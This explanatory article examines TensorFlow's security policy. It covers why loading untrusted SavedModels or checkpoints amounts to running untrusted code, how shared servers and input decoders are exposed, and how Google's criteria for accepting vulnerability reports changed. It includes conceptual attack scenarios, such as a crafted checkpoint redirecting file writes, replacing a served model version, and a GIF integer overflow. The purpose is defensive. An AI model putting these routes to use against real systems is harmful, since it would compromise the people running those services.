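# TensorFlow's "models are programs" security policy and its consequences

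## What a TensorFlow model contains and what happens when it runs

TensorFlow is Google's open-source framework for building and running machine-learning models. Its developers state in the project's security policy (SECURITY.md in the code repository) that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code." If they are right, a downloaded model can do roughly what a downloaded program can do to a computer and deserves the same suspicion. People who download models from strangers tend to think of them as data, more like photographs than programs.

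A model is untrusted when the user has no good reason to trust its maker or the path by which it arrived. Most such models are probably harmless, which makes the risk easy to overlook. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes two assumptions that newcomers may make. They may assume that a trusted library will execute only its own code when it loads a model, and that the model will only compute a prediction and won't do anything else, such as contact a network. Both assumptions can fail because of the way TensorFlow stores and runs a model.

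### The parts of a model

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of arithmetic steps on arrays of numbers. In TensorFlow, the arrays are called tensors and each step is an operation, or op. Some of the numbers, called weights, come from training. Most people build models from ready-made layers in Keras, a Python library, rather than writing them op by op. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes Keras as the high-level interface and TensorFlow as the engine underneath.

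The engine executes a graph, which, according to TensorFlow's *Introduction to graphs and tf.function*, is a data structure made up of ops and the tensors that flow between them. A developer writes an ordinary Python function, and TensorFlow records its ops in a graph, a process known as tracing. A phone or server can then run the graph without a Python interpreter.

An op in a graph is only a name with some settings and connections. The compiled code that carries out the op on a given processor is called a kernel. TensorFlow's tutorial *Create an op* uses an example op, ZeroOut, which copies a list of integers and replaces all but the first with zero. The developer registers the op's name, inputs and outputs, then writes the kernel in C++, possibly with separate versions for ordinary processors and graphics chips. TensorFlow comes with kernels for its standard ops, but anyone who wants to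 use ZeroOut has to load its compiled library separately. So a model lists the ops to execute, but the code that executes them comes from the user's own installation.

On disk, a graph takes the form of a GraphDef, a structured record in Google's protocol buffer format. The weights go into a checkpoint, a file of saved variable values that is of no use without a separately supplied graph or program. A SavedModel is a directory that combines the two, and TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes it as a complete TensorFlow program. It has these parts:

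| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| `saved_model.pb` | The graph, with named entry points ("signatures") through which a user can call it |
| `variables/` | A checkpoint with the weights |
| `assets/` | Files that the graph reads, such as a vocabulary list |
| `assets.extra/` | Files for people or other tools, which TensorFlow ignores |
| `fingerprint.pb` | Hashes that identify the contents |

### One image classifier, from disk to prediction

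The example in that guide uses MobileNet, a small pretrained image classifier supplied by Keras, and tests it on a photograph of the computer scientist Grace Hopper. If one person saves MobileNet as a SavedModel, another person who has only the resulting directory can load it with `tf.saved_model.load`.

TensorFlow's source code shows that the loader follows a fixed order. It first makes the graph's functions from `saved_model.pb` callable. It then rebuilds the model's objects, each after the ones it depends on, and fills the variables with the weights from the checkpoint. After that, it initialises resources, such as the lookup tables that some models need before they can produce output. A text model, for example, may have to read its vocabulary from the `assets` directory into a table.

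MobileNet has no such file to read. For a model that does, the initialisation is part of the saved graph, and the loader runs it automatically. TensorFlow's loader for version 1 models similarly calls an initialisation function from the saved model and passes it the paths of the asset files. The documentation for *tf.compat.v1.saved_model.main_op.main_op* also describes a group of ops that run when such a model is loaded. The model's maker can therefore have ops run before the user requests a prediction, so loading a model only to inspect it is not safe.

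To classify the photograph, the user's script shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, converts it to a tensor and passes it to the signature `serving_default`. For each op, the runtime, the part of TensorFlow that executes graphs, gives the input tensors to a suitable kernel and passes the result to the ops that need it. The output is a list of scores, one for each category. The script sorts the scores and looks up the category names in a separate label file. The top category for the photograph of Admiral Hopper is "military uniform".

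Very little of this work involves the rest of the computer, because a harmless classifier reads its own files and calculates. A program that wants to open a file, use the network or start another program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) traced these calls in TensorFlow, Keras and the rival framework PyTorch, and noted that matrix operations make none. It also listed the interactions with the operating system that harmless models need. There were five lists, covering loading and prediction in PyTorch and Keras and prediction alone in TensorFlow, and each had between 4 and 21 entries.

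TensorFlow does not restrict a model to that pattern. In an older version of the policy, TensorFlow's developers warned that the framework "itself is not a sandbox". A sandbox limits which files, networks, processes and resources a program can reach. A graph runs with the permissions of the TensorFlow process, which are normally those of the account that started it. On a laptop, the graph can therefore reach the owner's documents and saved passwords, and on a company's server it may be able to reach customer records or credentials for other machines.

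### Why stored data can act as a program

A SavedModel can contain a program, even though the SavedModel guide says that "no Python code is saved" when TensorFlow saves a function.

TensorFlow's introduction to graphs gives the example of a Python function that returns its input if the input is greater than zero and otherwise returns zero. Tracing turns this function into a list of records, with one each for the input, the constant 0, the comparison, and an op named `StatelessIf`, which has a field for each of the two branches. The records are inert text, but the runtime evaluates the comparison and then executes one of the branches, so the graph turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0. The conversion also preserves loops.

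A script in an interpreted language such as Python is also a text file that does nothing until an interpreter reads it. TensorFlow's developers made that comparison in the older policy.

Branches and loops let a model compute more or less anything, but a model that only computes can at worst return wrong answers or use up memory and time. The greater danger comes from ops that read and write files or communicate over a network. TensorFlow has these ops because training jobs read data from disk, save their progress and spread work across machines. The runtime treats them no differently from a matrix multiplication. If a graph contains a file-writing op with a path and some content, the kernel writes the content to that path.

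A comparison with ONNX, a cross-framework model format, supports this reading. Like SavedModel, ONNX stores a model as a graph with its parameters, but it permits only a limited set of predefined machine-learning operators, which external libraries can extend. For that reason, Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely in ONNX, while they classify SavedModel as a format that allows it by design. Both formats store graphs as data, so the difference in risk lies in which ops a graph may use.

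A file that holds only numbers cannot add ops to a graph. If the user's own trusted graph multiplies pixels by weights that come from an attacker, the attacker can spoil the predictions, but the graph uses the weights only as values in the arithmetic. However, if a graph contains a branch that depends on a stored value, whoever supplies the value chooses the branch. The user also still has to get the graph, or the code that builds it, from somewhere. Digregorio and colleagues argue that weights-only sharing in general moves the trust problem to the model's code without solving it.

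### How far "equivalent" holds

Elsewhere in the policy, TensorFlow's developers write more cautiously that the ops available to a saved graph are so powerful that users "should assume that the TensorFlow process effectively executes arbitrary code". Arbitrary code means any instructions an attacker chooses. The developers are advising users what to assume, not claiming that a graph can do everything a program can.

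The comparison hardly matters for some kinds of harm. For example, a graph needs only file and network ops to read a private file and send its contents to a stranger.

Taking full control of the machine requires one more step. Programs are files, and so are the libraries they load and the settings that determine what starts when a user logs in. An attacker who can write to every file that the user can write to can usually alter one of these. The next time the computer reads the altered file, it runs the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions, in a process that may have nothing to do with TensorFlow. Security researchers therefore treat the ability to write any file as close to the ability to run any code, although the code runs after a delay.

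Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI*, had to rely on exactly this step. The older policy listed the starting of additional processes among the things that TensorFlow may do when it executes a graph. The two researchers, who searched the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for ops open to abuse, nevertheless had no direct way to launch a program from a graph, and they went through a written file instead. (Zhu and colleagues had published other working attacks with TensorFlow's own functions a few months earlier, in *My model is malware to you* (2025).)

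A graph that writes instructions to a file depends on another program to follow them. That may never happen if TensorFlow runs under an account that can write only to an empty scratch directory, or in a temporary environment that the user deletes after the prediction. A script that can start programs directly doesn't depend on another program reading a file.

A graph is weaker than a Python script in other ways too. A script can import any library on the machine and define new functions as it runs, while a graph can only combine ops that the receiving installation already has and cannot bring its own kernels. A saved graph is also fixed. In an example from the SavedModel guide, a function traced for single numbers raises an error when the user calls it with a list of one number, because the Python code needed to trace a new version is gone. A user can also list a graph's ops by name before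 running it, although the names are an imperfect guide. Nabeel and Starov found file and network access behind functions whose stated purpose was printing or debugging.

"Equivalent" is too strong a description of what graphs can express, but it is close to right when deciding whether to load a stranger's model on a machine where a compromise would matter. An attacker doesn't need all of Python if writing one file in the right place is enough.

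### Three routes to harm

A malicious model can use documented ops, exploit bugs in kernels, or run embedded Python code, and much of the dispute over TensorFlow's policy depends on which of these mechanisms is at issue.

The simplest way for a model to do harm is through an op that works as documented. In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers gave the example of a `FileWriter` that writes a file, which is expected behaviour even if the file is the attacker's. An update could prevent this only by removing a feature that legitimate models use, so the defence has to come from outside TensorFlow, by limiting what the process can access.

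Kernels can also have bugs that a malicious graph can exploit. They are written in C++, which handles memory directly, and they receive settings chosen by the graph's maker. In a variant of ZeroOut in TensorFlow's tutorial, the graph's maker specifies which position in the list should keep its number, and the kernel checks that this position exists before it copies anything. Without the check, a graph could specify a position far beyond the end of the list, and the kernel would read and write memory that belongs to something else. This may only crash the process, but it can also give an attacker control of it, even if the op is meant only for arithmetic. The developers' own example was a `MatMul`, a matrix multiplication, that allows arbitrary code to execute. Correcting the kernel removes the problem for everyone who installs the corrected version.

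TensorFlow's graphs contain no Python, but Keras can store Python code inside a model, chiefly in a Lambda layer, a part of the model that can hold arbitrary code. An attacker can use this code without exploiting a bug in a kernel or going through a file. CERT/CC warns that it runs with the same permissions as the application that loads the model, and counts the SavedModels of Keras 2 among the affected formats. A loader can at least try to recognise this code and refuse it. A download may also include a Python script or a compiled op library alongside the model, and a user who runs either is plainly running its maker's code.

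A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's design should prevent. The faulty `MatMul` fits that definition, but the `FileWriter` does not, however much damage its file causes. Google and CERT/CC have disagreed about whether embedded Python fits it. The label matters because administrators and automatic scanners use CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to help identify what to patch. A project may also publish its own notice, called an advisory, which TensorFlow numbers in the form TFSA-year-number. A graph that does harm through documented ops would normally get neither a CVE nor an advisory, so installing every patch leaves an administrator as exposed to it as before.

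## What the policy says about models, checkpoints, servers and inputs

Besides a malicious graph, a stranger might supply a checkpoint, a picture, a request to a server, or a second model on the same machine. TensorFlow's developers address each of these in the policy. Near the end, they state that for all of them, they recognise an issue as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a scenario they have described as safe. In each clause, they are therefore both advising users on what to protect and deciding which bug reports they will reject.

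The policy covers every repository in the TensorFlow organisation, not just the main framework.

### Graphs and SavedModels

The clause on graphs covers GraphDef, SavedModel and any equivalent format. Users can either trust the model's maker and the path by which the model reached them, or run it in a sandbox. If a malicious model corrupts memory through a faulty kernel, the developers treat the bug as a vulnerability only if someone could also exploit it through a benign model in production use.

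Users can't rely on a third choice, inspecting the model and running it if it looks harmless. In the policy's section on sharing models, TensorFlow's developers concede that there are currently "no good ways to detect malicious models/graphs/checkpoints". In an older version, they said that a stricter inspection, permitting only a few safe ops, was possible in theory, but they still recommended a sandbox. Someone would have to decide which ops are safe, and *My model is malware to you* describes an attack, TensorAbuse, that relies on hidden capabilities of TensorFlow's own functions. A permitted op can also have a bug in its kernel.

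### Checkpoints

The developers give more conditional advice on checkpoints, saying that the risk depends on the graph or code that uses them. Most of the values in a checkpoint are usually weights, but they don't have to be. In an example from TensorFlow's developer guide *Training checkpoints*, the checkpoint also holds a step counter, the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the program's position in the training data. A variable can also hold a true-or-false switch or a piece of text.

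To restore a checkpoint, TensorFlow starts from the object that the program is loading and follows the names of its parts, for example from `net` to `l1` to `kernel`. If the checkpoint has a value under the same path, TensorFlow copies it into the variable there. TensorFlow doesn't restore values that have no matching variable, but whoever supplies the checkpoint chooses the value of every variable that the trusted program restores.

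Suppose that a company has written its own photo classifier and invites outsiders to submit weights for it, so that it can compare their accuracy. The graph multiplies pixels by weights. It also has a leftover debugging feature that saves a copy of each picture if a stored switch is on. Three of its variables matter here:

| Variable | Value in the company's checkpoint | Value in the stranger's checkpoint |
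|---|---|---|
| `weights` | Trained numbers | Trained numbers, perhaps better ones |
| `keep_copy` | False | True |
| `folder` | A temporary directory | The public directory of the company's website |

With the company's checkpoint, the graph skips the debugging feature and returns its scores. The stranger's checkpoint changes this as follows:

1. TensorFlow restores all three values without an error, because the names and types match.
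2. A customer submits a photograph, and the graph computes a good set of scores.
3. The graph reads `keep_copy`, finds that it is true and takes the branch with the file-writing op.
4. The graph joins `folder` to a file name, and the kernel writes the customer's photograph to the public website.

The graph is exactly the one that the company wrote. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem, since the scores are fine. TensorFlow's `assert_consumed` check passes only if the checkpoint and the program match exactly, but the stranger's checkpoint would pass it too. The check compares which variables exist, so it would not catch a `folder` value that points to a website.

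The example combines two weaknesses, and either can be enough. In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers described a graph in which a stored variable selects between a harmless branch and an unsafe one. In the current policy, they warn against using a string variable to build a filesystem path. If the company's graph saved every picture, with no switch, the stranger could still redirect the copies. If the graph read a file from a stored path, the stranger could make it read a different one. If the text that the graph writes also came from a variable, the stranger would control both the file's location and its content, and could plant instructions for another program to run.

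Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends that model makers choose a safe file format or convert their models to one before sharing them. But even a "weights only" file, in a format that cannot hold code, can be dangerous because of what the graph does with its values. For example, a graph could be built to do something harmful when it reads the value "true" from the file.

The same attack can work on a complete model. The `variables` directory of a SavedModel contains a standard training checkpoint, so someone who can replace only that directory can change the behavior of a graph that the user has good reason to trust.

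In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers told anyone who accepts checkpoints from users to audit the graph carefully and run it in a sandbox. The audit has to find each place where a restored value reaches a branch, a file op or a network op. TensorFlow can list the name, shape and type of every value in a checkpoint before restoring it. This helps a little, because a string or a single true-or-false value stands out among large arrays of decimals, but a branch can just as well depend on an ordinary weight.

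It is better to keep paths and switches out of variables. According to TensorFlow's guide, checkpoints ignore ordinary Python strings and numbers. If the company kept `folder` as a Python string, its own code would set the path no matter which checkpoint it loaded.

The developers' rule on bug reports makes fewer distinctions than their advice. They list "running untrusted models or checkpoints" among the discouraged uses, with no exception for checkpoints loaded into a harmless graph. Read literally, this would exclude even reports of a memory bug in the code that reads checkpoint files. The company would be responsible for fixing the flaw in the photo classifier in any case. As the developers wrote in the older policy, graphs can contain vulnerabilities of their own.

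### Compilation and eager mode

Two clauses concern how TensorFlow executes a model. The first is about XLA, a compiler that turns a model's computation into machine code for a particular processor, and JAX, a Python library for numerical computing that uses XLA. TensorFlow's developers write that compiling a model "should be safe" if the user uses the entry points that the two projects' documentation recommends, but they don't extend this assurance to running the compiled model.

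They also warn that some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools are not fit for untrusted data. They don't name the tools, but OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* describes several likely candidates. These are command-line programs that work on HLO, XLA's intermediate representation of a computation. One of them, `run_hlo_module`, compiles a file, runs it and compares the result with that of a reference implementation. Another, `hlo-opt`, prints the code at a chosen stage of compilation. An engineer might use such a tool to find out what a suspicious model does, and would need a sandbox for that too.

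Eager mode, the default in TensorFlow 2, executes each op as soon as the Python program reaches it, without first building a graph. This makes programs easier to debug, but it skips the ops' shape inference functions. These functions calculate an op's output dimensions from its input dimensions, and some also check for bad values and reject them. Eager mode skips those checks unless the kernel repeats them.

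TensorFlow's developers consider the effect on security small. They argue that an attacker would need to control the model to exploit a missing check, and that someone who controls the model can already run code. This is convincing for malicious models but less so for malicious inputs, because in principle a user who controls only the dimensions of an input might also reach a kernel that relies on the missing check. The developers advise against serving models in eager mode anyway, partly because it is slower, and an operator who follows that advice avoids this potential risk.

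### Two servers with different risks

Training a large model can take many machines. TensorFlow connects them through servers, called `tf.train.Server` or, in newer versions, `tf.distribute.Server`. According to TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.Server*, each server belongs to a cluster, carries out a particular task in a job and can communicate with every other server in the cluster.

The developers left out authorisation and encryption to make this fast. The server accepts connections from anywhere and executes the graphs it receives without checking them. Anyone who can reach it over the network can therefore run code with the permissions of the account that started it. The maker of a malicious model has the same power, but only after persuading someone to download the model. TensorFlow's developers say the server is for internal communication only, so the operator has to keep the whole cluster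 on an isolated network. Anyone who reported that the server runs a stranger's graph would be describing its intended behaviour.

ModelServer, the usual program of the separate TensorFlow Serving project, answers requests for predictions. An operator chooses which models it loads, and clients send inputs to them. In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers noted that ModelServer also has no authentication by default, but that a stranger who reaches it can run only the graphs already loaded on it. They thought an operator who had carefully audited those graphs could safely expose ModelServer to an untrusted network, but they still recommended authentication, a sandbox and a separate account with few permissions.

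The set of models is fixed only as long as the configuration is. According to TensorFlow's guide to configuring ModelServer, someone can change it in three ways:

- A program can send the server a new configuration through a call named `HandleReloadConfigRequest`.
- If the operator has switched on polling for the configuration file, the server periodically rereads it and loads or unloads models to match.
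- The server looks for new versions in each model's directory and by default serves the one with the highest number.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If an attacker can write to the directory that holds versions 42 and 43, adding a malicious version 44 may be enough to replace the model. Because loading a SavedModel can already execute ops, the new graph's ops could run before any client requests a prediction. An operator can tell ModelServer to serve only version 43. This stops the automatic switch to version 44, but it doesn't stop an attacker from overwriting version 43's files. The operator also has to prevent untrusted clients from making the call that replaces the configuration. Otherwise, the two servers differ much less than they seem to.

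### Several tenants on one server

A company may let several teams or customers, known as tenants, run their models on the same installation. ModelServer can load many SavedModels and run them in parallel. Since every tenant who supplies a model can run code in the service, TensorFlow's developers warn that one tenant may access another's data unless something outside TensorFlow prevents it. They give the same warning about tenants who supply only checkpoints.

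The developers ask for isolation of the network as well as the data. Without network isolation, a tenant could connect to another tenant's part of the service, or send graphs that run under the other tenant's identity and with that tenant's permissions. The developers make "the users", meaning whoever builds the service, responsible for designing all these barriers, and they don't count a missing barrier as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. Tenants can hardly check whether the barriers exist. If the service lets tenants use one another's models, its operator is supposed to sandbox the models and tell tenants that they are practically running other people's code.

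A model can also harm other tenants without touching their data, by using up the machine's resources. In the older policy's example, a graph uses `tf.tile`, an op that repeats an array, to make so many copies that the result doesn't fit in memory. TensorFlow should then stop with an orderly error, which its developers regard as correct behaviour. A surrounding service that isn't built to handle the error may still fail.

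In the current policy, TensorFlow's maintainers concede that one model could bring down an entire server by exhausting its resources. They don't treat this as a vulnerability because models can exhaust resources in too many ways and operators have other remedies, such as rate limits, access control lists, and monitors that restart a broken server. These remedies have gaps. A restart doesn't help for long if the server loads the same model again. Tenants also share more than memory. ModelServer can group requests into batches for speed, and according to TensorFlow's guide, it schedules these batches globally for all the models on the server.

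The last risk comes from the processors that run models, which are often graphics chips (GPUs) or TPUs, Google's own chips for machine learning. Published research suggests that one program on a GPU may be able to learn about another through a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from traces such as timing or memory use. Bugs in a GPU could also let an attacker leave malicious code running after the attacker's own job has ended. TensorFlow's developers refer reports of such problems to the chip's maker. They offer operators no specific defence, and a sandbox that restricts only files and networks would not stop these attacks. A service with very sensitive data may have to give each tenant a separate chip.

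### Input data

A service that classifies customers' photographs has to accept files from strangers, even if it never accepts a model from one. For some of these files, the developers do take responsibility. Judging by the security history of the libraries that decode them, TensorFlow's developers consider eight formats safe for untrusted data:

- PNG, BMP and GIF, for images
- WAV, for sound
- RAW and RAW_PADDED, apparently for plain bytes that TensorFlow reads directly as numbers
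- CSV, for tables stored as text
- PROTO, for structured records in the protocol buffer format

They ask users to process everything else in a sandbox, including any format that needs the add-on package tensorflow-io. Their example is a malicious video that exploits a bug in TensorFlow's video code and takes control of the machine. The list also omits JPEG, probably the most common photo format.

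Staying within the list takes some care. Despite its name, `decode_png` also decodes JPEGs and GIFs that are not animated, according to TensorFlow's *tf.io.decode_png*. The more general decoder in TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.DecodeImage* detects from a file's content whether it is a BMP, GIF, JPEG or PNG. An attacker can therefore name a JPEG `holiday.png`, and either function will pass it to the JPEG decoder. To exclude JPEGs, a service has to check the first bytes of each file before it calls TensorFlow.

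The developers don't explain at length why untrusted inputs call for more protection than untrusted models, but the reason follows from how a graph works. A model's owner chooses the ops in its graph, and a stranger's picture can only pass through those ops. The picture decoder's only legitimate job is to turn bytes into an array of numbers. If a picture makes it write a file or execute instructions, the decoder has a bug, which the developers can fix without removing anything legitimate users need. They can't simply block a stranger's graph from writing files, because legitimate graphs write files too.

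Whether a file counts as a program or an input depends on how TensorFlow uses it more than on its type. For example, a GraphDef is a protocol buffer, a format that the developers consider safe for inputs. Its bytes are an input when a trusted graph parses them as a record, but a program when TensorFlow loads them as a graph.

A model in a safe format can still be unsafe to expose. In the older policy, TensorFlow's developers warned that it is easy to write a model that must not receive untrusted inputs, and that any sufficiently complex software has bugs. A graph that opens a file named in a CSV table is insecure even if TensorFlow decodes the table correctly. The developers' comparison with Python applies here too, because how well a program handles hostile input depends on how carefully it was written.

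"Safe" here means that the developers will treat a bug as their responsibility, not that there are no bugs, so they tell users to install security updates. Kuppala and Witcher (2026), in *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, announced that work on TensorFlow would from then on be limited to security and other bug fixes, dependency updates and community contributions. They promised more effort on vulnerabilities, with extra releases as required. The announcement also covers TensorFlow Serving.

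A flaw in TensorFlow Serving shows that the project can treat an input and a model differently even when they do similar damage. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025) describes how certain requests in JSON, a common text format for structured data, could make a function on the server call itself without limit until the server crashed. Google assigned the CVE. The attacker needed neither an account nor a model on the server. The flaw received a severity score of 8.9 out of 10, although its only effect was to make the server unavailable. OSV's *CVE-2025-0649* (2025) gives 7.5 under an older scoring system. If a tenant's model had exhausted the same server, the policy would have ruled out a CVE. JSON is not among the eight safe formats, so Google evidently does not apply the list strictly to requests that its own server is designed to answer.

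### Who has to protect what

The policy states some of the answers in the last column explicitly. Those marked "probably" follow from the rule that a vulnerability has to occur in a scenario the developers describe as safe.

| Scenario | What the developers assume | Who must protect against harm | Would they accept a bug report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs an untrusted graph or SavedModel | It can execute arbitrary code | The person who runs it, with a sandbox | No, unless a benign production model can also trigger the memory bug |
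| Someone loads an untrusted checkpoint into a trusted graph | The risk depends on what the graph does with the values | Whoever wrote or runs the graph | No |
| Someone compiles an untrusted model through the recommended XLA or JAX entry points | Compilation should be safe | The developers, for compilation; the user, for running the result | Probably, for compilation only |
| Someone opens an untrusted model in the compiler's debugging tools | Some tools cannot handle it safely | The user | Probably not |
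| An operator serves a model in eager mode | An attacker would need to control the model to exploit the missing checks | The operator, by not using eager mode | Probably not |
| A stranger can reach `tf.train.Server` | The stranger can execute arbitrary code | The operator, by isolating the network | No |
| A stranger sends a harmful request to ModelServer | The current policy has no separate clause | The operator and the developers | Sometimes; Google assigned a CVE for the JSON crash |
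| Tenants share a server | Each tenant who supplies a model or checkpoint can execute code | The operator, by isolating tenants | No, if the problem is missing isolation |
| A model uses up memory or time | Models can do this in many ways | The operator, with limits and monitoring | No |
| An attacker exploits a shared GPU or TPU | The chip may leak data or have bugs | The chip's maker and the operator | No; the report goes to the chip's maker |
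| A trusted model receives an untrusted file in one of the eight safe formats | TensorFlow can decode it safely | The developers, by fixing bugs; the user, by installing updates | Yes |
| A trusted model receives an untrusted file in another format | The decoder may be exploitable | The user, with a sandbox | No |

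## Which bugs TensorFlow accepts as vulnerabilities, and how that changed

In December 2017, Blade, a security team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, announced that it had found a serious flaw in TensorFlow. The news site TechNode reported that the team found the flaw while reviewing TensorFlow's code and told Google about it. *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* (Dou, 2017) reports that Blade's head, Yang Yong, warned that hackers could take over applications built with the faulty code. Neither article describes how an attack would work or mentions a security policy.

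The first seven entries in TensorFlow's early register of advisories all credit Blade. One has no number, and the others are TFSA-2018-001 to TFSA-2018-006. The register gives no dates, but the unnumbered entry affects the oldest versions, up to 1.4, so it may be the flaw from December. Five of the seven concern a file that an attacker has prepared:

- A malformed BMP picture makes TensorFlow read memory outside the picture's own data.
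- A malformed GIF makes TensorFlow follow an empty memory address, which normally crashes the program.
- A checkpoint's metadata file causes another out-of-bounds read.
- A configuration file for the XLA compiler can crash the program or expose other parts of its memory, according to OSV's *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer* (2019).
- A malicious model for TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices, can crash the program that converts such models and may let the attacker run code, according to Corgea's *Improper Restriction of Operations within the Bounds of a Memory Buffer*.

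From the beginning, Google issued advisories for bugs triggered by malicious models as well as by malicious images. Under the current policy, only the two image bugs would clearly qualify as vulnerabilities.

The policy probably dates from about the same time. The older version of the policy includes an encryption key for confidential reports, and the creation date stored in the key is 26 January 2018, a little over five weeks after Dou's article. The part with the key can't be older than that, though the rest could be. The text was in place by November 2019, when it appeared in a dated package of TensorFlow's code. Blade's reports may have led Google to set up a formal process, but the developers don't mention Blade in the policy, and the timing could be a coincidence.

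### The older test: did TensorFlow misbehave?

Under the older policy, TensorFlow's developers considered a graph's behavior a vulnerability only if it was "outside the specifications of the operations involved". The faulty `MatMul` could count as a vulnerability under this test, but the `FileWriter` could not, because it behaved as specified.

They also gave a general rule for bugs in memory handling. Any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it didn't own or "terminate in an unclean way" was a vulnerability. They made no exception for bugs that only a maliciously crafted graph could trigger.

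Under its rule on unclean exits, TensorFlow accepted as vulnerabilities many bugs that only crashed the program. A clean error after an oversized `tf.tile` request was not a vulnerability, but TensorFlow's developers issued an advisory in 2021, TFSA-2021-196, because a very large request crashed the program instead.

### The present test: who could exploit it?

Under the rewritten policy, TensorFlow's developers may recognise memory corruption in an op as a security issue "only if" someone can reach and exploit it "through production-grade, benign models". The decision now depends on whether an attacker could trigger the fault without supplying the model, as well as on what the op did wrong. The policy no longer includes the general rule about unclean exits.

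Two bugs from 2023, described by stack.watch, a site that tracks CVEs, show the difference. The first, CVE-2023-25801, is in an op that shrinks pictures by summarising small regions. The graph's maker sets a shrinking ratio for each of the data's four dimensions, and two of the ratios have to be 1. If they aren't, the kernel may free the same memory twice, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. This bug shouldn't count as a vulnerability under the present test, because an honest maker would use the correct ratios and someone who only sends pictures to the finished model normally can't change them.

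The second, CVE-2023-25667, appears to be the bug that the register lists as a crash on opening a GIF with several frames. TensorFlow multiplies the number of frames by the height, width and number of colour channels to find out how many values it has to store. The result can be too large for the type of integer that holds it, which has a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. One Full HD frame has 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, so:

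- 345 frames have 2,146,176,000 values, which fits.
- 346 frames have 2,152,396,800 values, which doesn't.

At 30 frames per second, a screen recording of about 12 seconds is enough. The sender needs no control over the model, and the developers consider GIF one of the formats that are safe for untrusted data. This bug has a much better chance of being accepted as a vulnerability under the current test, although the reporter might still have to show that it does more than crash the program.

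The developers ask anyone who reports memory corruption in a model to "please demonstrate an exploit" against one of the models from Alphabet, Google's parent company, on tfhub.dev. That site has since moved to Kaggle, but the policy still gives the old address. The reporter has to find a published model that uses the faulty op, find an input that reaches the op with the right values, and then turn the corruption into a useful attack. This can take far longer than finding the bug.

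TensorFlow's developers ask reporters to demonstrate a vulnerability on a model that Alphabet has published on tfhub.dev, though they may accept other evidence. This request is narrower than the rule it is meant to support. A hospital's own production model may depend on an op that none of Alphabet's published models use, so an attacker could exploit a bug in that op even though the reporter couldn't demonstrate it on a published model. The developers also don't define "production-grade" or "benign".

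TensorFlow's developers probably rewrote the policy between late 2022 and May 2024. Android's copy of TensorFlow contains the older policy alongside draft release notes for version 2.11.0, for which the project was announcing security fixes in November 2022. The code-analysis site Code Climate had stored a copy of the new text by 20 May 2024. The new text includes no author, date or explanation of why the developers changed the test.

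### Four reports under both tests

A graph that writes a malicious file through a documented op isn't a vulnerability under either test, because the op works as intended and doesn't corrupt memory. The attacks in *My model is malware to you* use TensorFlow's functions in this general way, so the policy rewrite made little difference to them.

The outcome is different for a crafted graph that crashes TensorFlow. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29591* describes a bug in TensorFlow Lite's `While` op, which repeats part of a model in a loop. The op relies on separate subgraphs, but an attacker could build a model that used the same subgraph for each. The subgraph would then keep calling itself until the program ran out of the memory reserved for unfinished function calls. Google accepted the report in 2021 and promised a fix in version 2.5.0 and in new releases of four older versions. Under the present test,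 Google would almost certainly reject the report, because an honest developer has no reason to build such a loop and the attacker would have to supply the model.

In the next case, TFSA-2022-060, an attacker doesn't need a malicious model. The command-line tool `saved_model_cli` lets people inspect and run SavedModels. According to GCVE's *Google TensorFlow 2.9.0 Release Candidate 1*, part of the tool passed text from the user to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. An attacker who controlled the text could open a connection to the machine and run commands on it. This could happen if, for example, a website built the tool's command from text that visitors entered in a form.

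TensorFlow's maintainers had kept this feature because several of their tests used it. They removed it and issued an advisory, although they didn't think the impact was severe, since people always run the tool by hand. They had issued an advisory with the same title (TFSA-2021-167) for the same tool the year before.

It is harder to predict how TensorFlow's developers would treat this report today. The rule about benign models concerns memory corruption, but this bug was a code injection, and a user could be attacked through it even if they trusted the model completely. On the other hand, Python expressions are not on the list of safe input formats, and the developers don't accept bugs in parsing any other format as vulnerabilities.

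A similar report on the bug bounty site huntr, dated 31 March 2023, concerns `saved_model_cli` loading a user's file in a way that could execute Python code hidden in it. The report was closed as "informative", which normally means that it is worth knowing about but doesn't qualify as a vulnerability. That could mean the practice had already become stricter by then, but huntr doesn't show who made the decision or why.

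The last report, CVE-2025-0649, is about the malformed JSON request that crashed TensorFlow Serving. Under the older policy, malicious input that triggered incorrect behavior was "likely a vulnerability", and an unclean exit always counted as one. Google issued the CVE in 2025, when the new policy was in force. It still makes sense to treat the crash as a vulnerability, because an operator can't run a prediction service without accepting requests.

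| Report | Older test | Present test |
|---|---|---|
| A graph writes a malicious file through a documented op | No | No |
| A crafted graph crashes TensorFlow Lite (CVE-2021-29591) | Yes; Google accepted it | Almost certainly no |
| `saved_model_cli` executes text from the user as code (TFSA-2022-060) | Yes; Google accepted it | Unclear, but perhaps no |
| A JSON request crashes TensorFlow Serving (CVE-2025-0649) | Yes | Yes; Google assigned a CVE |

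### The rise and fall in the numbers

TensorFlow's register and the public CVE catalogue show the same pattern: a very steep rise in 2021, another busy year, and then a collapse.

| Year | Advisories in TensorFlow's register | CVEs counted by stack.watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6, plus the unnumbered entry | Not listed |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 |
| 2021 | 200 | 201 |
| 2022 | 170 | 164 |
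| 2023 | 20 | 22 |
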